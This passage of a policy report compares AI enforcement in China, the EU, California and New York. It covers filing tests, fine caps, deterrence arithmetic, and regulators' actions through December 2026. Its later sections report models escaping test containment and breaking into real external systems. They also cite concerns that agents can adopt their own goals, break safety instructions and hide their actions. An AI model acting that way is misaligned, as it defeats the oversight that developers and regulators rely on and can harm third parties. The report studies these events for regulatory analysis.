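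For a chatbot built on a company's own model, Sheehan's argument is stronger. But the procedure lacks some of the things that make a licence predictable. Officials have no published criteria for their own tests, and they don't formally reject anyone. One of the lawyers pointed out that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. This could leave the company worse off than a refusal would, because after six months of retraining its model it may have no decision to challenge in court.

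Bit Wise suggests that the rules might also lead some companies to sell mainly to businesses, where the hurdles are lower, or to launch abroad while they wait. But several lawyers believed that officials interpreted "public-facing" broadly enough to cover some products meant only for business customers.

### Powers after launch

A filed service remains under supervision. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections, to explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports". These duties apply without a prior finding or a failed request for documents, which the EU requires before some evaluations. The article doesn't mention model weights, but its wording is broad enough that a company would struggle to refuse deeper access.

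Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Because the duty concerns what the model produces, it doesn't clearly apply to a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used to generate anything illegal.

When officials find a problem themselves, they often begin with a summons (*yuetan*), a meeting where they tell a company's managers what to fix. A summons isn't a penalty, but the company usually has strong reasons to comply quickly. Regulators must look to other statutes, especially the Cybersecurity Law, before using the warnings and suspensions in Article 21.

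China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment raised the maximum fines and added the law's first article on AI. Under that article, the state will support research, training data and computing infrastructure, and improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't create a filing duty or require any particular test. The law's rules on prohibited information are of more practical use against AI companies. If an operator fails to stop such information from spreading and the case is serious, regulators can suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence.

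Apps are easy to remove because a handful of Chinese phone makers run most of the app stores. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reported that Huawei had added a special check of generative AI filings to its store. The CAC has foreign services blocked. It also reviews products more cautiously if they depend on foreign software or infrastructure, according to Yin and colleagues, because these are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls required by Chinese rules.

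Foreign brands can still pass. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on the phone itself had completed the filing, and Merits & Tree names Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI among them. Under the standard, a security module on such phones must check the model's output against a keyword library and keep safety logs, and the company must update the library when the phone is online.

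Since 15 July 2026, companion chatbots have faced further rules on matters such as emotional dependence. According to Yin and colleagues, a companion service must undergo another security assessment when it reaches a threshold such as a million registered users, so it may have to satisfy the CAC again after launch.

### Whom the CAC has punished

The CAC used these powers on a large scale in its 2026 campaign. Xinhua's account of the first phase lists models without the required filing or registration first among the targets, ahead of weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and 26,000 accounts, and had removed nine open-source datasets.

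These totals show little about how officials treat the companies that build large models. Xinhua doesn't break the 14,000 products down by type of breach, so the number of unfiled models among them is unknown. It names no company that received a penalty, and it presents the companies it does name as good examples. DeepSeek, for instance, had added tools to detect abnormal training data, and Zhipu had built a model to review content.

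The second phase focused on how people used AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven groups of typical cases, with names partly masked. Most concern social media accounts that posted fake disaster scenes, videos using celebrities' faces or voices, or absurd new versions of classic novels. Only the last group concerns AI products themselves. Several platforms hosted chatbot characters whose pictures, descriptions or conversations were pornographic or otherwise harmful to children. Operators that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but Xinhua doesn't say which platform received which penalty.

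The same article credits four of China's best-known chatbots (ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie) with vetting their training data strictly and limiting prohibited output. A harsher account in the newspaper app 羊城派, *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), says regulators had pressed the four to inspect themselves and improve how they caught content harmful to minors. This is plausible, since Chinese regulators often work that way, but the report isn't entirely reliable because it gives 5.61 million deleted items as the total since the campaign began, although the first phase alone had removed more than six million. Even if its account is right, the four companies received instructions rather than penalties.

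The clearest named case is Alien Chat, an AI chat service whose founder faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated, according to Yin and colleagues. The case shows that an AI company's founder can be personally liable for what a model produces. But Alien Chat was a small business, and the charge concerned obscenity.

The CAC had a similar focus in late 2025, when Bird & Bird's *China TMT* described action against misuse such as impersonation. None of these published cases involves a penalty against a leading developer for its main model's capabilities.

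This doesn't prove that the CAC is lenient with the leading developers. It can hold a model back before launch, so it has less need to punish the developer afterwards, and a private summons leaves no public record. Large companies also have the staff to run thousands of test questions and negotiate with officials, so they may break the filing rules less often than small ones.

### What the tests look for

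The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongdoing (such as copyright infringement and monopolistic conduct), harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

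No item on the list is specifically about a model helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or escaping its developer's control, which are the main dangers that California's and New York's laws address. Some items could partly cover these dangers. For example, instructions for making a virus more deadly would presumably count as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit. A careful company might therefore include questions about these dangers in its test bank, but the standard doesn't require it to.

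A model could also meet the pass rates while giving a small number of very dangerous answers. Suppose the Hangzhou company's bank of 2,000 questions included 50 about biological weapons, and the model gave full and accurate help with every one. Those answers would make up 2.5 per cent of the total, so the model would still meet the 90 per cent threshold if its other answers were acceptable. An average works reasonably well for insults or copyright, where each bad answer does limited harm, but poorly for risks where one answer could contribute to thousands of deaths.

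The same calculation would allow 50 subversive answers. Officials' own tests probably make up for this on political topics, because everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests concentrate on content. Nobody described comparable official tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

A question bank also tests only a finished chatbot's answers, not what the model can do with tools, over many steps or without its safeguards. The standard does include some useful security measures, such as regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), monitoring for malicious inputs and emergency plans. Xinhua reported that during the 2026 campaign the developer MiniMax was also blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. These steps reduce misuse by ordinary users, but they wouldn't show whether a model could carry out a serious attack by itself.

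An earlier version of the requirements, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covered the same mix of subjects. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group that translated both documents, noted that some of the risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, were familiar internationally. It considered the guidelines on China's political system and history specific to the country's heavily censored internet. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* inferred that the government's top priority was keeping control of information, and that providers had lighter pre-launch duties for other risks. The current standard is much more detailed but keeps the same order of priorities.

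The tests also miss any model that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

### A strict gate or a negotiated one

Chinese officials already have access to public chatbots before launch, the means to keep them offline, and a long list of technical requirements, all of which support the view that the system is a strong one. Bit Wise suggested that a licensing system might one day become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. The CAC could probably begin screening public models for help with biological weapons without a new law, but it would need new test questions and people competent to judge the answers.

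The opposing view is that companies and officials work out the terms between them, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Lawyers told Bit Wise that one applicant's experience might not match the next's, and one reported that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower companies' compliance costs. The number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold, from 190, and officials are unlikely to examine each one as closely as they did the first few dozen.

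Local governments also want their companies to succeed. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models as an industrial achievement, alongside the number of users the city's models have attracted. Officials in a city that competes on this measure have an interest in helping applicants pass.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so some of the companies that take the test helped to set its thresholds. Companies help write technical standards in many countries, and their engineers know things that officials don't, but their involvement makes it unlikely that the thresholds are too high for the leading developers to meet. The standard also has limited legal force because it is a recommended national standard, marked "GB/T", and not a mandatory one.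 The 90 per cent threshold appears in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates come from an appendix "for reference". CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies competed so fiercely and replaced their models so quickly.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Individual guidance and shorter waiting times help companies, but they don't necessarily lower the standard a model has to meet. A recommended standard can be binding in practice if officials reject filings that don't meet it. The two views mostly describe different parts of the same system. Officials seem willing to negotiate over timing, paperwork and commercial risks, but much less willing to allow politically unacceptable chatbot answers about the Communist Party.

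A harder case would be a leading Chinese model that answered every political question correctly but gave expert help with a dangerous virus. The CAC could in practice hold the model back, but this would set back a company that the government wants to compete with American laboratories, over a risk that the CAC's standard doesn't name. No published case shows the CAC doing this, but it announces only successful filings, so the public might never learn of such a case.

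## How large the penalties are

The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's worldwide turnover, while California and New York set fixed amounts that the largest laboratories earn in minutes. China has no single maximum. Its measures on generative AI set no fines, so regulators have to rely on other laws.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
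| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for having no disclosure statement |
| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | 100,000 yuan, for example for failing to file |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan for failing to stop prohibited information, if the consequences are especially serious |
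| China's Data Security Law | 10 million yuan for endangering "core" state data |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the preceding year's turnover |

At 7 yuan to the dollar, a Chinese company that refuses to file its algorithm risks a fine of about $14,000. That is trivial for any company that can afford to train a large model, and it would worry far more about losing its service. Only the law on personal information allows a fine that could hurt a large Chinese developer. A developer might face such a fine for training its model on stolen medical records, but not because the model helped someone make a weapon. The CAC showed that it will impose very large fines over data in July 2022, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this law and the two above it in the table.

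Chinese regulators can also fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each under the Cybersecurity Law. The penalties in the EU, California and New York apply only to the company.

In the EU, the €15 million cap applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of a larger turnover exceeds it. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30 per cent of a year's sales. The 3 per cent cap is fairly low by EU standards. Christoph notes that the maximum is 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act and 4 per cent under the EU's data protection regulation.

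### The cap for withholding information

In the European Commission's published text, which includes the 2026 amendments, Article 101(1) sets a single cap of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for all four grounds for a fine, including refusing to supply documents and giving a misleading answer. Christoph was therefore also wrong to write that a provider risks at most 1 per cent or €7.5 million if it ignores a request for information or denies access to its model.

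The 1 per cent figure probably comes from Article 99(5) of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*), which covers misleading replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some AI systems. It does not cover the AI Office's requests to providers of general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act also caps fines for misleading answers at 1 per cent, so a lawyer who knew that law might expect the same cap here.

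A lower cap on fines for withholding information would give companies a reason to hide breaches. If a company could be fined up to 1 per cent of turnover for hiding a damaging test result, but up to 3 per cent for the breach that the result revealed, it might choose to hide the result. A single cap removes that incentive. But the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of each infringement, so a company that sent its documents a week late should expect a much smaller fine.

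### The maximum fines against company revenue

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, according to Verdict. An EU fine in 2026 could therefore reach $12.1 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $127.58 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. At that rate, Alphabet would take in the amount of the maximum fine in almost nine days. The maximum fine would equal about 30 per cent of the quarter's operating income.

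Anthropic is growing so fast that a fine based on the previous year's revenue is small relative to its current sales. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. Its maximum EU fine in 2026 is therefore about $138 million. By November 2026 its sales had reached an annual rate of $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026), or $138 million about every 15 hours.

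The cap will rise sharply if the Commission waits. Article 101 doesn't specify which event the "preceding financial year" precedes, but in EU competition cases that event is the Commission's decision. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and PYMNTS mentions $11.5 billion in a single quarter. If Anthropic's revenue were only $11.5 billion in each of the year's last two quarters, its total for 2026 would be about $39 billion. A fine for the same conduct could then reach $1.2 billion in 2027, more than eight times the maximum a year earlier.

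Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, had revenue of 996.3 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2025. The table shows how long each company would take to earn revenue equal to the maximum penalties, based on the latest sales rates for Alphabet and Anthropic and Alibaba's average rate for that financial year.

| Company | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
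|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | EU: $12.1 billion | 3% | 9 days |
| Alphabet | California: $1 million | 0.0002% | 1 minute |
| Alphabet | New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.0007% | 3 minutes |
| Anthropic | EU: $138 million | 3% | 15 hours |
| Anthropic | California: $1 million | 0.02% | 6 minutes |
| Anthropic | New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.07% | 19 minutes |
| Alibaba | EU: 29.9 billion yuan | 3% | 11 days |
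| Alibaba | China, Cybersecurity Law: 10 million yuan | 0.001% | 5 minutes |
| Alibaba | China, personal information: 49.8 billion yuan | 5% | 18 days |

A fixed fine takes a larger share of a small laboratory's revenue. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024. A fine of 10 million yuan would have cost it about 3 per cent of that. The EU's fixed amount of €15 million, or about 120 million yuan, would have cost it almost 40 per cent.

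The EU figures for Alphabet and Alibaba apply only if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, including search advertising and online shopping. It does this in competition cases, where the law treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one "undertaking". Article 99 of the AI Act uses that word, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover. A company might therefore argue that the provider is one subsidiary with much smaller sales. The Commission would probably win, since otherwise any group could reduce its fines by putting its models in a separate company, but no court has ruled on this.

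### What counts as one violation

In California and New York, the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company releases four models without an outside test that it promised in its framework. It falsely states in each model's transparency report that the test took place, and sells each model for 90 days before running the test.

| Way of counting | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
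|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each skipped test and each false report | 8 | $8 million | $22 million |
| Each model, each day | 360 | $360 million | $1.08 billion |

The last method would make a negligible penalty serious. Either state's total would exceed Anthropic's maximum EU fine in 2026. But New York's total of $1.08 billion would equal only about 19 hours of Alphabet's revenue.

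Neither statute defines what counts as one violation, although the wording gives some guidance. In California, a developer faces penalties if it fails to publish "a compliant document", makes a prohibited statement, fails to report "an incident" or fails to comply with its framework. Counting each document, statement and incident separately fits this language well, but failures to comply with the framework are harder to count. A missed test could count as one violation, or as more than one if the framework also required an executive to review the results.

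Daily counting has the least support, because the New York State Senate wrote a daily penalty into the section on disclosure statements but not into the section on the Attorney General's lawsuits. A court would probably conclude that legislators left it out of the second section deliberately. Under the daily penalty, a company that went a year without filing a statement would owe $365,000, which Alphabet earns in about 23 seconds.

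It is unclear when New York's higher cap applies. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the final wording, which allows up to $3 million "per subsequent violation" but doesn't specify what the violation must follow. The New York totals in the table assume that the second skipped test already counts. A company could argue that the higher cap applies only after a court has penalised it once, which would reduce the per-model total from $10 million to $4 million. The sponsors' statement on the signing refers to "repeat violations", which fits either reading.

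A state might obtain larger penalties under ordinary consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and New York's law on deceptive business practices allows up to $5,000. California courts have sometimes counted a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a laboratory had falsely advertised its safety tests to a million Californians, and each person counted as one violation, the theoretical maximum in California would be $2.5 billion. A judge would almost certainly award much less, because courts must consider how serious the misconduct was and the constitution forbids excessive fines, but the penalty for lying to customers could still be far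 larger than under either frontier AI law.

### How the American maxima fell

California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the legislature was considering SB 53. The California Legislature listed the reduction among several changes made to answer opponents' concerns. This sounds like a simple tenfold cut, but the earlier version reserved its highest penalty for a narrow group of cases. In the July 2025 amendments, the California Legislature proposed these tiers:

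- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for each later one

A company that knowingly endangers people for the first time faces the same maximum penalty under the final law as it would have under the July text. The final law lowered the maximum only for repeat offenders in the worst category, and raised it for minor breaches. Under the July text, the fine for an accidentally late report was at most $10,000, and a first-time offender had 30 days to correct the mistake without any penalty. The final law has no grace period and allows up to $1 million for any violation. A court must still set the amount by severity, so the penalty for a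 late report should remain small.

New York made a larger cut. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) preserves the original text of the RAISE Act, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, along with an injunction. The 2026 amendment lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and removed the injunction. Morrison Foerster says this brought the penalties closer to California's. The bill's sponsors instead stressed that $3 million was more than California allowed.

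Even the original amounts would have been small for the largest companies. Alphabet earns $30 million in about half an hour, and Anthropic in a little over three hours. California made a more important change earlier, when it dropped SB 1047's penalties based on the cost of training. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, these could have reached $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation, and the maximum would have risen automatically with training costs.

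### When a fine deters

Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have described deterrence with a simple condition. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the regulator detects the breach and succeeds in penalising it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach. A $10 million fine that a company has a one in ten chance of paying has an expected cost of $1 million, so it deters only breaches worth less than that.

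Suppose a laboratory with Anthropic's revenue can release a model two weeks early by skipping a test. The following inputs are all assumptions. The early release adds $20 million in profit, which is less than 1 per cent of the company's current two-week sales. The chance of a penalty is 25 per cent. Skipping the test breaches the company's framework in the United States and its duty to assess systemic risk in the EU, and each regulator imposes the maximum penalty for one violation.

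| Maximum fine | Expected cost at 25% | Chance of a penalty needed to outweigh $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $250,000 | None is high enough |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | $750,000 | None is high enough |
| EU in 2026: $138 million | $34.5 million | More than 14% |
| EU in 2027, if 2026 revenue is $39 billion: $1.2 billion | About $300 million | Less than 2% |

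The American fines are far too small to deter the breach. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would pay $1 million or $3 million and keep most of its $20 million gain. If the chance of a penalty were 25 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to make the breach unprofitable.

In this example, the EU's fine deters the laboratory from skipping the test only if the Commission is willing to impose a fine close to the maximum. If it imposed a tenth of the 2026 maximum, the expected cost would drop to about $3.5 million and skipping the test would be profitable. If an early release was instead worth $100 million because it helped the laboratory win customers from a rival, the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed 72 per cent to deter it.

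The condition leaves out costs other than the fine, including some of those a company fears most. If we also assume that the EU accounts for a fifth of the laboratory's sales, a restriction that stopped those sales would cost it about $44 million a day. The loss would exceed the maximum fine for 2026 after just over three days. For the same reason, a Chinese developer would take a suspension much more seriously than a fine of 10 million yuan.

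A public penalty could also drive away customers. Banks and hospitals often require their suppliers to obey the law, and a court's finding that a laboratory broke its own safety promises might let them end a contract. Injured people could use the same finding in lawsuits for damages. A company preparing to sell shares must tell investors about serious legal risks, and the announcement of an investigation could cost it more than any resulting fine. Anthropic already warned in its share prospectus, as Franzen reported, of liabilities that its insurance might not cover.

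Bad publicity from a breach can harm a laboratory's business, but this effect is unreliable because many breaches would interest only specialists. Customers who depend on a laboratory's model may also stay after a scandal, particularly if its rivals have similar records.

The condition also omits other factors that weaken fines. The company gains at once but may pay the penalty years later, when the money matters less to it and the executives who skipped the test may have left. A laboratory that believes it is racing to build the most powerful model may also value a lead of a few weeks far more than the extra sales it would bring.

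The condition also leaves out the harm to everyone else. California and New York count property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so even a company that was certain to pay it would bear almost none of the cost of a disaster through the penalty. Victims might recover much more by suing, if they could prove the model caused their losses and if the company still had the money to pay.

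## What regulators had done with the powers by December 2026

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had used only one of its formal powers over general-purpose models, the power to request information. California's Attorney General appears not to have sued any developer under SB 53, and New York's law had not taken effect. Chinese regulators had acted against thousands of AI products, but no published penalty concerned the capabilities of a leading developer's main model.

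### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Other accounts give later dates because the news came out in stages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced them publicly on 1 September.

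The Commission has not named the recipients, but a spokesman said there were more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). That report and the one in The Star suggest a single set of requests about both safety and copyright, while Euractiv describes two inquiries, one into the security practices of leading developers and another into copyright at more than 30 companies. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties under Article 55. The most likely explanation is that most of the companies had to answer only about copyright and training data, and that a smaller group, whose size is unknown, also had to answer about safety.

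Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape, as Constantin reported.

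Not every leading developer received these questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them for months. A request is therefore not a sign of suspicion, and a company that didn't get one may have answered the same questions informally.

**Copyright and training data.** The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Euractiv reported that many had published very little or nothing. The Commission wrote to developers that hadn't published the required form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

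This inquiry may produce results sooner than the one into safety, because anyone can check whether a company has put a summary on its website. Judging whether a laboratory has protected its weights well enough takes confidential documents and a lot of expertise.

Mätzler said the title "Simple request for information" made the document sound easier than it was. Supervision had been very cooperative until August, but the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

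### Break-ins during tests

The requests went out a few weeks after two laboratories admitted they had lost control of models during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said the same month that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, in tests that should have kept them away from real systems. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model.

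The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, examined the Hugging Face case. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not think that stopping this incident gave any assurance about more capable agents.

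How a regulator can check the laboratory's fix depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If the main problem was a badly isolated test environment, the AI Office can ask for the laboratory's new security rules and check them largely on paper. If training produced a model that hides its actions, the laboratory may not know whether it has fixed the problem, so documents won't be enough. The AI Office would need access to the model and people able to test it.

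The Commission's language became much sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers "to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

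Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration. The Commission had sent questions less than three weeks earlier and had not yet demanded access to a model or asked any company to change one. A few days later, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in response to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a pause to let safety research catch up. The claim may be true of the legal text, apart from the dispute over whether the Act covers testing, but nobody had yet seen most of the powers in use.

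### The report OpenAI did not file

OpenAI had a similar incident in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for distributing software. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit the incident report that the AI Act required. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euractiv.

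A report in May would have given the AI Office about two months' warning before the more serious break-in in July. The Office could not yet impose fines, but it was already in regular contact with the leading developers and could have asked the others whether their test environments were secure.

A missing report also looks like a simpler case than a flawed risk assessment. The Commission wouldn't have to show that OpenAI had misjudged a technical danger, only that the incident was serious enough to report and that OpenAI didn't report it, intentionally or through negligence. OpenAI would still have two possible defences:

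- It could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model in testing. The Commission's statement that the Act required a report depends on its own, disputed view that providers' duties begin with pre-training.
- It could object to a fine for conduct from before August 2026. The duty to report already applied in May, but Article 101 did not. The Commission might answer that the failure continued for as long as OpenAI filed nothing, including after 2 August.

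The Commission had not announced any penalty over the missing report by early December. This set an awkward precedent for a regulator that wants prompt reporting, because other laboratories could see that OpenAI had kept quiet about an incident and so far suffered only bad publicity.

### What the Commission asked about the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The news agency dpa-AFX had already reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies.

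The Commission can fine a company for leaving something out of its answers only if the request was formal, so the change from voluntary to formal requests matters even if the questions are the same.

The questions went beyond the incidents that the companies had disclosed. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to tell the AI Office about:

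- all instances in which their models breached containment
- whether any of these affected the EU
- what they had changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices as a result

The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Asking for "all instances" is a sensible way to find incidents like the one in May. A laboratory that has hidden an escape now has to disclose it or risk a fine. The AI Office could still struggle to check the list, because the best evidence is in the laboratory's own logs. It might learn of a missing incident from a whistleblower, or from the company whose systems the model entered, if that company noticed.

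The question about effects in the EU matters legally because the Commission's powers to investigate systemic risk and to request specific safeguards both depend on a risk at EU level. Hugging Face is an American platform, but many European developers use it. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, summarised by Uuk, said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. If the companies' replies confirm this, the Commission will have a stronger case for testing their models.

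The Commission has not mentioned a similar request to Google, even though Google disclosed an incident three weeks before news of the requests came out. Google may have satisfied the AI Office with informal answers, or the AI Office may have chosen to start with the two companies whose incidents it had been studying since July.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The panel has since contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

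This was useful work, but the panel doesn't seem to have used its stronger power, the qualified alert. The Commission's account of the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, doesn't mention one. Members spent that afternoon discussing the scope of their first work on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It isn't surprising that a panel less than six months old was still planning its work, but four months had passed since the break-ins.

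### Formal proceedings in prospect

In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that both companies had replied and that the Commission was assessing their replies. The spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", so it seems not to have carried out any evaluation or requested a restriction by then.

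| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission announces the requests |
| 11 September | A spokesman says the Commission could recall models in extreme cases |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds its special meeting; news emerges of the requests about the incidents |
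| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that proceedings could open within weeks |

Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI and Anthropic should have foreseen that a model with strong hacking skills might leave its test environment, and should have isolated it better, without having to treat the break-in itself as the offence. It would still have to show that the Act required a risk assessment at that stage.

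The answer may depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If a version of Sol was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a model that the Act plainly covered. Cornelißen reported that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU.

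OpenAI and Anthropic might also say the problem no longer exists. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can claim to have fixed a fault, or to have shut a model down and replaced it. A market restriction would then achieve little. Pandit thought it more important to prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators check whether companies were keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. Both companies have signed the code, agreeing to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

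The open letter asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. It also called for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. The second request is at least as important as the first, because a formal investigation based mainly on companies' own accounts could miss a careful omission.

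### California: an allegation but no known lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging OpenAI's work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

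OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The Midas Project disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework and the evidence about the model.

SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable for almost exactly this kind of case. But the case also shows how much latitude a developer has when it writes and interprets its own rules. A court would probably look at what the framework said on the day of the release, and an ambiguity that OpenAI created shouldn't automatically count in its favour. OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence if the text really allowed both readings.

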